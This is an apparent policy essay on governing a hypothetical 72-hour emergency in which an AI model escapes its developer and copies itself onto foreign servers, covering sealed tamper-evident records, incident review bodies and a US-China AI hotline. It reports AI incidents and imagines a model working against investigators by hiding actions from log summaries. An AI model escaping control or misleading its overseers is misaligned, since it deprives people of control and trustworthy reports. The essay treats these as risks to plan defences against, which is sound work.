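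The minutes of the formal meetings survived, but the inquiry lost some of the informal argument that preceded them, where people often admit their doubts. It got an unusually frank account from the private notes that Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, wrote in the evenings. Vallance said he had never intended them for publication, and the next chief scientific adviser may decide not to keep notes that an inquiry could use in the same way.

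American officials had a similar problem in March 2025. Michael Waltz, the national security adviser, set up a group on the messaging app Signal to discuss air strikes in Yemen. He called it "Houthi PC small group", after the cabinet-level Principals Committee, and accidentally included Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic. Members set some messages to vanish after one week and others after four. In the following weeks, the CIA told a court that its director's phone still held the name of the chat and some notices about settings, but none of the substantive messages. The defence secretary could give the Pentagon's inspector general only some of the messages, so the investigation into his part relied heavily on those The Atlantic had published.

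At the opposite extreme, President Kennedy had microphones hidden in the Oval Office and the Cabinet Room in the summer of 1962, and almost nobody on ExComm knew. Historians therefore have an accurate record of candid discussion, which they used to correct Robert Kennedy's memoir. But the president controlled the switch, and no tape exists of the meeting on 27 October where a few advisers agreed on the secret message about the missiles in Turkey, perhaps the most important decision of the crisis. Kennedy also knew when he was recording, so he, unlike the others, could perform for the tape.

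Nobody could responsibly copy this in a modern charter. It worked because the members did not know about it, and once one body had done it, members of later bodies would suspect it.

### What the law requires

Until the 1970s, American presidents owned their papers. After Richard Nixon resigned, an agreement with the government would have allowed the Oval Office tapes to be destroyed eventually, so Congress passed a law to take them. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 then made every later president's official records public property. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) explains that a president must ensure deliberations and decisions are "adequately documented". The public can request the records five years after the president leaves office, though the president can close some categories for up to twelve years.

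The future of the Presidential Records Act is uncertain. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department declared the whole Act unconstitutional and told the president that he did not have to comply. In May a federal judge, John Bates, ordered White House staff to keep obeying it. The order covers the president's and vice president's offices but not Donald Trump or JD Vance personally, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). In August four groups filed a brief defending the ruling, which American Oversight describes in *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026). At the October hearing, the appeal judges pressed the government's lawyer on the limits of a president's authority over the papers, as Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports. They had not announced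 a decision by early December.

One of the administration's arguments is the same as Greenspan's. It told the court that keeping the records could discourage advisers from being honest with the president, according to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). John Bellinger, a lawyer on George W. Bush's National Security Council, gave NPR a practical reason for keeping them. Bush's staff sometimes had to ask for Bill Clinton's papers because they were the only record of what Clinton had said to a foreign leader. In the invented example, officials have to tell another government about the machines on its territory, and their successors would need to know exactly what they promised.

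Judge Bates also read the Act as requiring officials to copy text messages from private accounts to official ones within 20 days. That is too slow for an emergency lasting three days, and a message set to delete itself after a week would be gone before the deadline. An emergency body could require members to use an official channel that saves every message, and to copy into it anything they send elsewhere by the end of the same day.

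Britain relies more on delay and anonymity. Government records normally become public after 20 years, which Parliament reduced from 30 in 2010, and ministers can keep sensitive ones closed for longer. Cabinet minutes usually record the conclusion and the main arguments without attributing them to individual ministers. The Cabinet Secretary's notebooks do record who spoke, and the National Archives has opened many of the older ones. The Bank of England's rate-setters debate in one meeting and explain their votes in another, and the Bank publishes a transcript of only the second, eight years later.

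Here is when the public could first read about an emergency that began on Friday 8 January 2027.

| Rule | Does it show who said what? | Opens |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve transcripts | Yes | Early 2033, since the Fed releases a whole year at once |
| Bank of England transcripts | Yes, but only when members explain their votes | 2035 |
| US presidential records | Depends on the document | January 2034, or up to January 2041 for some categories, if the president serves the full term |
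| UK Cabinet minutes | Usually not | About 2047 |

Minutes without names are probably enough to learn what the group knew and which options it considered, but, like the WHO's reports, they make conflicts of interest hard to spot. The group could keep a fuller record with names separately, to be opened later.

### Sealing a record until a fixed date

People will speak freely to a sealed archive only if they trust that it will stay sealed. From 2001, researchers for Boston College interviewed former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, who understood that their interviews would not be released while they were alive. Ten years later, the American authorities demanded some of the tapes on behalf of the Northern Irish police, and the courts made the college hand them over because an archivist's promise could not override a criminal investigation. An emergency body's records would need to be sealed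 by statute, and the statute would have to state any exceptions before members relied on it.

Records can also stay sealed too long. In 1992 Congress ordered the government to release all its records on President Kennedy's assassination by October 2017 unless the president certified that a release would cause harm. Two presidents postponed part of the release, and thousands of documents remained partly secret into the 2020s. When a law sets a fixed release date, someone other than the government of the day should decide on any delay.

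Even a record that stays sealed is of little use if the people it embarrasses can edit it. Computer scientists have a cheap way to make changes detectable, and web browsers already rely on something similar to check public logs of websites' security certificates. For an emergency body it could work like this:

1. At hour 3 the secretary types an entry with the time, what the group knows, what it has decided and who disagreed. A program adds a long random number and calculates a "fingerprint" of the whole entry, a string of 64 characters. If anyone later changes so much as a comma, the fingerprint comes out completely different.
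2. The entry for hour 4 includes the fingerprint of the entry for hour 3. Anyone who wanted to alter or remove the earlier entry would therefore have to alter every entry after it.
3. The secretary sends each new fingerprint to two outsiders, such as a court and the national audit office. They cannot work out the entry from it. Without the random number, they could guess a short entry such as "shut it down" and see whether the fingerprint matched.
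4. The secretary encrypts the entries and divides the key among five people, so that any three of them can open the record together but two cannot.
5. When the time comes, a reviewer opens the record, recalculates the fingerprints and compares them with the outsiders' copies.

The three-of-five rule protects against both loss and leaks. Suppose each holder independently has a 10% chance of losing their part of the key over the years. If the record needed all five parts, the chance of being able to open it would be only 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If it needs any three, the chance is:

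0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 99.1%

If each of the five holders instead had an independent 10% chance of being willing to open the record improperly, the chance that at least three would be willing would be about 0.9%. Five people appointed by the same minister would not be independent, so a court, the opposition and the audit office should each choose at least one holder.

This method shows only that nobody has changed an entry since the secretary sent its fingerprint. A false entry written at hour 3 would still pass the check, and a decision two ministers made in a corridor might not be recorded at all. An audio recording would help with the first problem, and a duty to report side conversations might help a little with the second. The encryption could also weaken over twenty years, especially given what AI developers found in 2026, so the sealed entries should be stored on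 a machine with no network connection.

Investigators shouldn't have to wait as long as the public for the record. A statute could let a reviewer read the full record within weeks, publish a version without names, and leave the named version sealed for, say, eight years. Some members would still speak less freely because the reviewer would read their words. We can't judge how much less from the Fed's experience, since its members were worried about everyone who might read theirs.

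### Inquiries, commissions and standing investigators

Review also takes time, and by the time a report appears the people who need it may already have handled the next emergency.

| Reviewer | Time taken | Recommendations adopted |
|---|---|---|
| British public inquiries, 1990 to 2017 | From 45 days to more than 13 years | No reliable total |
| 9/11 Commission | 20 months | 32 of 41 after seven years, by its former leaders' count |
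| US National Transportation Safety Board | Usually one to two years | More than 80%, by its own count |
| US Cyber Safety Review Board | About five to eight months | No reliable total |

A British public inquiry held under the Inquiries Act 2005 can compel people in the UK to give evidence and hand over documents. The Cabinet Office went to court in 2023 to avoid giving the Covid inquiry complete WhatsApp messages, and lost. But ministers decide whether to hold an inquiry and write its terms of reference. The Covid inquiry published its first report more than four years after the first lockdown. Follow-up is often weak. In 2017 the Institute for Government found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries held since 1990.

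A commission with a deadline is faster. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, President Reagan gave a commission 120 days to report, and it did so in June. It learned that on the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had argued against launching in such cold weather, and their managers had overruled them. Two of the engineers gave crucial evidence and later said their careers suffered for it. An inquiry into the Friday case might depend on the same kind of witness.

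A deadline also gives reluctant agencies a reason to stall. Congress gave the 9/11 Commission 18 months. The commission had to subpoena the aviation regulator and the Pentagon for records, and it needed a two-month extension to finish. A fairer rule might pause the deadline whenever an agency or company is late with evidence.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) already has investigators on call when a plane crashes, so nobody has to spend months hiring staff or decide whether to hold an inquiry. It publishes the facts and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or change a rule. The transportation secretary must reply to recommendations within 90 days. That requirement is easy to copy, but the high adoption rate of the NTSB's recommendations is not directly comparable with the 9/11 Commission's, because getting an airline to inspect a part is easier than getting Congress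 to reorganise the intelligence agencies.

Aviation has also dealt with the conflict between candour and records. Airliners record the pilots' voices, and American law forbids the NTSB from releasing the recording, though it may publish a transcript of the relevant parts. Courts cannot use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Victims' families can reasonably dislike this, but they can still sue using other evidence. The equivalent for an emergency body would be to record every call, give the recordings to the investigator and never broadcast them.

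### The problem of company evidence

The NTSB depends on manufacturers much as officials in an AI emergency would depend on a developer. Under its "party system", the manufacturer's engineers help collect the facts but do not take part in the board's analysis and cannot bring lawyers or insurers.

The limits of this became clear after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines plane on 5 January 2024. Boeing's workers had removed the panel during production and put it back without the bolts that held it in place. Boeing could not find any record of the removal. Two months later, the head of the National Transportation Safety Board told senators that Boeing had still not supplied the names of the workers involved. Boeing then supplied them. After a Boeing executive discussed the investigation with reporters in June, the board restricted the company's access to its findings. The cockpit recorder kept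 only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident.

The board still published its conclusions within 18 months. It could examine the aircraft and interview the factory's staff, so a missing document did not stop the investigation. Just as the board needed the aircraft, anyone investigating an AI incident would need a preserved copy of the model, its logs and the software that was running it. In the first hour, someone has to order the developer to save these. If officials had the model's weights deleted on Saturday, nobody could later test whether it would have copied itself again.

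The United States had a body of this kind for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, with the NTSB as its model. Its members were government officials and experts from private companies, and they could not compel anyone to give evidence. In April 2024 they nevertheless concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email accounts, and called its security culture inadequate. Microsoft had cooperated with the review, but a company facing worse consequences might not.

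In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. Congress had never established the board by law, so the new administration could dismiss them without anyone else's agreement. Members of the National Transportation Safety Board have more protection because a statute gives them fixed terms, though President Trump removed one of them in early May 2025.

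### Who could review an AI emergency

No existing body could carry out the whole review. The developer would be judging itself, and outsiders it invited might get as little access as OpenAI's reviewers did after the Hugging Face incident. A judge leading a public inquiry could question ministers well but would need help with the logs. The AI Security Institute has the expertise, but it would be reviewing its own work if it had tested the model beforehand or advised the emergency body. A parliamentary intelligence committee can read secret documents but has few technical staff.

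A small standing investigator could reasonably handle the technical questions, and a committee of legislators the political ones. The investigator would find out how the model escaped and what the officials could have known at each hour. The legislators would ask whether the restriction on the hospitals' model was worth the harm it did. Both would need the sealed record. The investigator would also need security clearances in advance, its own computers for running the model safely, and a legal right to evidence that did not lapse when the emergency ended. Its staff should not come from the developer or have taken part in the decisions.

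Secrecy limits what such a reviewer can publish. The reviewer could release a short factual account within 30 days, leaving out anything that would help someone steal a model or repeat an attack, and give legislators the full version. If the government removed a passage from the public report, the report could show where the gap was and give the general reason for it. Readers would still have to trust that the government had a good reason, and an opposition legislator who had seen the full text would be the best person to reassure them.

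Aviation has a treaty arrangement for investigations that need evidence from a foreign company. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the plane have the right to send representatives, who bring the manufacturer's advisers with them. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, Ethiopia led and the NTSB took part. Ethiopia's final report took almost four years and blamed the aircraft. The NTSB agreed that the design was at fault but thought the report said too little about the crew, and it published its objections separately when Ethiopia did not include them. A similar AI agreement would let the country with the second group of machines investigate events on its own territory. It would have to oblige the developer's country to supply the logs, since investigators couldn't collect them at the site.

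## Hotlines between governments

A hotline is a link that two governments keep ready for urgent messages during an emergency, when a treaty on investigations would not yet help. In the invented example, a second group of machines is still running in another country on Saturday evening, and officials need to reach its government while there is time to isolate the machines.

### The Moscow–Washington link

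On 26 October 1962, Khrushchev's letter offering a way out of the missile crisis reached the American embassy in Moscow at about 9:45 a.m. Washington time. The embassy had to translate, encrypt and cable it, and the last part arrived at the State Department after 9 p.m. Before Kennedy answered, Khrushchev sent tougher terms, which Moscow radio broadcast.

The Soviet embassy in Washington relied on commercial telegrams. Its ambassador later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way to the telegraph office (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Lawfare).

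The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. Operators typed messages on teletype machines, not the red telephone shown in films, because written text gives the reader time to think and can't be misheard. Each side wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated, so the receiver had the sender's exact words.

The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio route through Tangier served as a backup. Operators sent test messages every hour, often passages from literature. Each government encrypted its messages with tapes of random characters, which it delivered through an embassy and used only once.

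The link had its first real use on 5 June 1967, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Johnson after war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Operators had been testing the machines for nearly four years, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later recalled being surprised to learn that the line ended in the Pentagon. He had to get it connected to the White House.

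The leaders exchanged about twenty messages in six days. One of the most useful came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* off Egypt. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Two days later, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance. Johnson moved American ships closer to Syria, and the fighting ended that day.

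In October 1973, during another Middle East war, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used the link to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. The next day, the Soviet ambassador delivered a warning that the Soviet Union might act alone. American officials received the warning quickly and understood it, but it frightened them, and the United States responded by raising the alert level of its forces worldwide.

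Engineers added satellite routes in 1978, fax machines for maps and pictures in the 1980s, and e-mail in 2008.

Most warnings are too routine to send to a president. In 1987 the two governments therefore agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange notices of events such as missile tests. Staff work around the clock and use standard forms, which speeds translation. By early 2023 the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START arms treaty alone, or nearly six a day for twelve years. In 2013 they agreed to use the centres for serious cyber incidents as well.

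### The American record with China

The United States and China agreed on a link between their presidents in 1998 and a telephone line between their defence ministries in 2008, but they have had trouble using both.

After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for a week. In April 2001, when an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one.

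The record includes at least one success. In October 2020, after American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack, General Mark Milley called his counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and Li took the call, which Milley made to reassure him.

In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes the silences to Chinese officials not wanting to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have chosen a response, which may take days. This delay would be a serious problem in a 72-hour emergency, though less so for a written notice than for a phone call, because an official can read a notice and pass it upwards without having to reply immediately.

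### Whether hotlines encourage risk-taking

Supporters of hotlines think governments often get into crises by misreading each other, so a quick explanation can prevent one. Critics reply that a government may take more risks if it expects to be able to explain itself afterwards. Some Chinese strategists have compared a military hotline with the United States to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. They would rather American ships and aircraft stayed away from China's coast.

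The disagreement depends on how much a hotline lowers the risk that an incident becomes a dangerous crisis, and on how many more incidents it leads governments to cause. Suppose that 10% of incidents become dangerous crises without a hotline and 6% do with one. The hotline then reduces the number of crises unless it leads governments to cause at least two-thirds more incidents (10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.67). Nobody knows the real figures, and comparing crises with and without hotlines would be misleading because leaders use them mainly when relations are already bad.

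The critics' argument is stronger for state hacking with AI than for accidents in a company's AI tests. A hotline between governments is unlikely to make an engineer more careless, but a government could let an AI agent attack a rival's power grid and then use the hotline to call the attack a malfunction. The Soviet foreign minister told Kennedy in person on 18 October 1962 that Soviet aid to Cuba was defensive, and a faster link would only have delivered that lie sooner. A claim of accident would be more believable if the activity stopped soon afterwards and the sender offered evidence the other side could check.

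### The agreement of September 2026

The United States and China had held their last official dialogue on AI in May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*), and their presidents agreed to start a new one in May 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*).

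Both governments announced an agreement within a week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official texts, which are almost identical. The governments promise a dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel", though the American text uses the term super intelligence where the Chinese text uses AI.

Bessent nevertheless said in an interview published on 3 October that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Beijing had already agreed in principle, so he was presumably talking about how the channel would work. Talks before Xi's visit had covered uncontrolled AI agents and terrorists or criminals using AI for cyber and biological attacks. Bessent thought China had become more worried after Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

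Four days later Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed a secure channel between the US and China, modelled on the 1963 link. It would cover a major malfunction, a loss of control over an autonomous system, or another serious incident that threatened either country's security. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) notes that this is a policy proposal, not a law.

China's public response has been friendly but general. On 28 September its foreign ministry said China was willing to continue exchanges with the United States on AI, while insisting that the UN should be the main channel for governing it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

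Progress since then is hard to see. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to set up a direct channel to report serious incidents promptly, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent described an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports nothing from him about the channel. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

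### What an AI channel must settle

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert.

Staffing may be the hardest of these. The two countries held their first AI dialogue under their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), but trade officials are an odd choice to receive an urgent warning outside office hours. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department also handles AI, and Washington has no single equivalent. Choosing the wrong office could be dangerous. In January 1995, Norway told Russia's foreign ministry that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported the rocket as a possible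 missile, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike.

An AI channel therefore needs an office on each side that is always open, with a list of the military commanders, network defenders and officials who must see each kind of notice. Each office's duty officer should be able to confirm receipt within minutes without asking a minister, though answering the message can take longer.

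The decision to notify another government should depend mainly on whether that government might mistake the incident for an attack. This is easier to judge early than how much harm the incident will do. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during a training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's individual records. Australia is a close US ally, but if the service had been Chinese, Beijing might have suspected American spies. Anthropic's mistaken visa applications went to the model's home government, so they would not require notifying China.

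Minor cases could go into a weekly summary, so that urgent notices stood out. Regular traffic would also keep the staff in practice.

Governments will worry about revealing sensitive information in a notice. A notice could list the affected machines and recommend protective steps without describing the model's abilities or how it escaped. This is harder if the model escaped through an unknown software flaw, because the other country needs to know about the flaw to defend itself but could also use it against someone else. The sender could first recommend blocking a particular service, then reveal the flaw once a fix was available. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information.

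The receiver also has to know that a notice is genuine, especially if an AI system can fake an official's voice or the usual networks have failed. The encryption tapes used in 1963 did not rely on a mathematical problem that an AI model might solve, so this year's discoveries about encryption would not have broken them.

A hotline that encrypted messages with single-use keys would also need a way to detect tampering. Someone who controlled the line and could guess the wording of a standard form could alter part of the encrypted message without knowing the key, for example by changing a 0 to a 1. Each message would therefore need a code, made with a second single-use key, that would reveal any change. Officials could exchange both sets of keys in person.

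An AI hotline differs from a nuclear one because a government may depend on companies for the information it shares. The United States carries out the missile tests it announces, but it has learned of some AI incidents only because developers reported them. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, argues that copying the nuclear centres would be pointless without regulation that makes companies accountable. This may be too strong, since a government can pass on what a company reports voluntarily, but it cannot do so until the company reports it.

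Companies should not send notices on the hotline, because the other government could not tell whether a notice represented the state's position. Each office could instead have direct lines to its country's developers and hosting companies, with an engineer on call to check draft notices. Companies could still warn each other through their own security teams.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue that would include industry representatives, agree on definitions and notification procedures, and review incidents. The dialogue would be modeled on an agreement under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. China called off those talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. The AI hotline's rules should therefore keep it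 open even if the dialogue stops.

### A sample notice

The following text is an illustration, and no government has adopted it. In this example, the Friday case began on 8 January 2027, and the developer's government is writing to the country with the second group of machines.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Real incident, not an exercise. First notice. |
| Sent | Saturday 9 January 2027, 23:30 UTC |
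| Known facts | A copy of an AI model is running outside its developer's control. Some of the machines are in your country. The annex lists their addresses. |
| Cause | Under investigation. Our government did not order or authorise this. |
| Harm | None confirmed. |
| Our actions | The other machines we know of are offline. We are taking no action against machines on your territory. |
| Request | Please disconnect the listed machines from all networks. Leave them switched on, and do not wipe or copy them. |
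| Next message | By 02:30 UTC, even if we have learned nothing new. |

The first line is there because, in June 2008, Slovenia quickly alerted its neighbours to a small leak of cooling water at a nuclear plant but mistakenly sent some of them a form that described the incident as an exercise. The line about the sender's own actions serves the same purpose as Johnson's message about the *Liberty*. The entry for the cause is based on a suggestion by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University that a hotline message could describe an AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

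The request not to copy the machines' contents is the notice's weakest point, because the sender is telling another government where to find one of the world's most capable AI models and cannot stop it from keeping a copy. Officials should probably notify an ally at once. With a rival, they might first spend an hour or two trying to reach the hosting company, but the model or a thief could make further copies in that time. The emergency body should decide in advance how long to wait.

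### Whether anyone would admit an incident early

One objection to hotlines is that no government will volunteer an embarrassing secret to its main rival. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile that landed in Pakistan. Both countries had nuclear weapons and their armies had a hotline, yet India did not publicly admit the accident for two days. Pakistan complained that India should have told it immediately. In an AI crisis, the government of the developer's country would have more excuses for waiting, because it might not know for days whether the developer's model was responsible.

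The record on nuclear accidents is partly encouraging. Since Chernobyl, countries have promptly notified each other of much smaller events, as Slovenia did. It helps that they can grade an event on an international scale from 0 to 7, so they can report a fault without announcing a disaster. In 2017, however, monitors across Europe detected a radioactive cloud that scientists traced to the southern Urals. Although this made the release hard to keep secret, Russia denied that its plant there was the source.

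An AI incident is easier to hide than a radiation leak, and the best reason to admit one early is fear of retaliation. If an American model is damaging a Chinese power company's computers, the United States gains little by staying silent while Chinese generals decide whether it has started a war. That reason is much weaker if the model has only copied itself and hurt nobody.

American companies have sometimes made the choice easier by disclosing incidents themselves. OpenAI publicly linked its models to the Hugging Face attack a day after its staff made the connection, so a government could have kept the incident secret for only a day longer. China's developers may disclose less, and the United States might have to send notices for some time before it received one. Those notices would still reduce the chance that China mistook an American accident for an attack.

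## Deciding when information and communications fail

The people who must approve a hotline notice before a government sends it may be unable to reach each other. Or they may be able to talk but not know whether their information is true. The usual remedies for these two problems conflict. Letting fewer people act makes sense when members are out of contact, but one person acting alone is easier to fool.

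### 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the White House and the Pentagon each started a conference call. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*, the FAA and White House calls did little for the immediate defence. The Pentagon's call mattered most, but for its first 48 minutes it did not include the FAA, which knew most about the hijacked planes. Operators had faulty equipment and trouble finding secure phone numbers. The FAA joined at 10:17, fourteen minutes after United 93, the last of the four planes, had crashed. Its representative had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the agency's decision-makers.

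President Bush left Florida on Air Force One at about 9:54. He told the 9/11 Commission that for a time he could not reach Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, and that the line to Vice President Cheney, who was in a shelter at the White House, kept cutting off.

Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide told Cheney that a plane was 80 miles away and asked whether fighters could engage it. Cheney said yes, and later said Bush had agreed to this in an earlier call. The commission found no written record of that call, though the records are incomplete. Joshua Bolten, a White House official in the room, suggested confirming the order with Bush, and Cheney called him at 10:18. The plane was United 93, which had already crashed, but the Secret Service had been following its projected path.

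The order reached the military's north-eastern air defence centre at 10:31 as an instant message. Officers there did not pass it to the pilots over Washington because they were unsure what the pilots should do with it. The pilots' only instructions were to identify aircraft. At 10:39 Cheney told Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and had already shot down a couple of planes, but he was wrong on both points.

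Cheney could not have known this, because nobody at the far end of the chain had reported back. An emergency body should treat an order as carried out only when the person who carried it out confirms it. In the Friday case, the body should consider the servers isolated only when an engineer at the hosting company reports that they are off the network, not when a minister tells the company to isolate them.

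### Fukushima, March 2011

A tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on the afternoon of 11 March 2011. *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, an official inquiry document from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, reconstructs what the prime minister's office knew over the next four days.

At about 4:45 pm the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), reported that it might be unable to get water into two reactors. At about 5 pm Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked the head of the nuclear regulator where the plant's emergency generators were, and the regulator could not tell him. TEPCO staff came to help but had few details. When officials asked Kan to declare a nuclear emergency, he questioned them about the reactors and the law, but they had not brought the legal texts. He then left for a meeting with party leaders. The declaration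 came at 7:03 pm, more than two hours after TEPCO's report.

The TEPCO executives advising Kan relied on mobile phones for news of the plant, but the phones did not work in the crisis centre under his office. Ministers learned from television that a reactor building had exploded on the afternoon of 12 March.

Kan had flown to the plant that morning to question its superintendent, Masao Yoshida, because he expected to have to make decisions about a site he could not see from his office. The visit gave him a first-hand account but took up Yoshida's time during the accident. The next day, TEPCO sent three liaison staff to Kan's office with fax machines and computers. This was less disruptive, and communication improved afterward.

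The most alarming misunderstanding happened over a working telephone. On the night of 14 March, TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, called ministers to say that staff might have to evacuate, without making clear that essential workers would stay. Ministers thought TEPCO meant to abandon the plant and debated this until about 3 am. Kan summoned Shimizu, who at about 4 am denied that TEPCO meant to abandon it. A written message stating who would leave and who would stay might have prevented the hours of debate.

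Kan responded by setting up a joint headquarters inside TEPCO's building. An AI emergency body could similarly send two or three officials to the developer on Friday night. They would see the logs themselves and could ask an engineer in person what a sentence meant.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Governments now depend even more on mobile networks, which need electricity. On 28 April 2025 the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal, and some areas were without it for up to 16 hours, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributed the failure to many interacting technical factors, not to an attack.

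Mobile masts switched to batteries and generators just as people who had lost their home internet moved onto mobile networks. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) compares Portugal's four operators using signal data from phones.

| Operator | Customers without any service at the worst point |
|---|---|
| MEO | Just over 16% |
| NOS | Nearly 30% |
| Vodafone | Almost 70% |
| DIGI | More than 90% |

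Most DIGI customers lost service within four hours of the power failure. Vodafone's service was at its worst at about 7:30 pm, eight hours after the failure, when the last batteries were running down. A committee whose phones still worked at lunchtime could therefore have lost service by the evening.

Portugal has a separate radio network for its emergency services, called SIRESP, but not every member of the government could use it on the day of the blackout. Lusa's *Blackout exposed flaws, led to stronger response* (2026) reports that a minister admitted the radio channels were vulnerable too. The government has since given its members SIRESP terminals and created an operations centre with a crisis manual. According to Euronews (2026), a parliamentary group wants hospitals and emergency services to have 72 hours of backup power, and other critical infrastructure to have 24 hours. An emergency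 body's own building should also have 72 hours of backup power, because the Friday case lasts exactly that long.

### Faked officials and suspect analysis

Restoring the phones would not help much if the person on the other end were an impostor. In May 2026, a businessman in Singapore received a WhatsApp message, apparently from the Secretary to the Cabinet, inviting him to a meeting with the prime minister. He joined a Zoom call with people who appeared to be the prime minister and other officials from Singapore and abroad. Scammers had fabricated all of them with AI, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Advisory on Scams Involving Impersonation of Senior Government Officials* (2026). He transferred at least S$4.9 million before he contacted the real Cabinet Secretary and discovered the fraud.

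The scammers told the victim that the meeting concerned a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz and showed him forged documents, according to Shin Min Daily News' *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister’s Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026). He also signed a confidentiality agreement, which gave him a reason not to ask anyone else. Real crisis meetings involve the same urgency, secrecy and unfamiliar faces, so members of an emergency body may be easier to deceive during a crisis than at other times.

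Attackers are already targeting officials. The FBI has evidence going back to 2023 of people impersonating White House and Cabinet-level officials, and in the current campaign impostors use cloned voices, partly to obtain sensitive or classified information (CyberScoop). In May 2025, the FBI warned of messages meant to build trust before the sender broke into the target's personal accounts. An attacker who succeeds can write from an official's real account, so recognising the number is no protection. A compromised phone could also let the attacker listen to the meeting.

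Officials may use AI to summarise logs, translate messages or transcribe calls, and some of those tools may run on the model they are investigating. The output of those tools could be wrong because the model made an ordinary mistake, a thief had altered the model, or the model was working against the officials.

Spot checks work well against ordinary mistakes but are almost useless against a deliberate omission. If a summary misreports 5% of the log entries, an engineer who compares 60 random entries with the originals has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If a summary hid one of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, 60 random checks would have about a 1 in 300 chance of finding it.

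People could read everything instead. At ten entries a minute, reading 17,600 entries would take one engineer about 29 hours or ten engineers about three, which is slow but possible in a 72-hour emergency. A sensible compromise would be to let an unrelated developer's model sort the logs on an isolated machine, and have engineers read every original entry that a major decision depends on. They could also look for evidence that no AI model has handled, such as the hosting company's own measurements of how much data left its servers.

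Before an emergency starts, the body needs a list of the AI tools its members use and the developer of the model behind each one. Otherwise, officials could switch off a suspect model and only then discover that their translation service depended on it.

### Staying in touch and checking who is speaking

The simplest aid is a priority telephone scheme. The US government, for example, gives selected officials access codes that put their calls ahead of others when networks are crowded. This would have helped in Portugal in the first hours, but priority calls still can't connect through a mast whose batteries are dead. Portuguese regulators have proposed dedicated emergency SIM cards and better backup power, according to Review Energy's *Portugal's critical sectors adopt renewable solutions in post-blackout recovery*.

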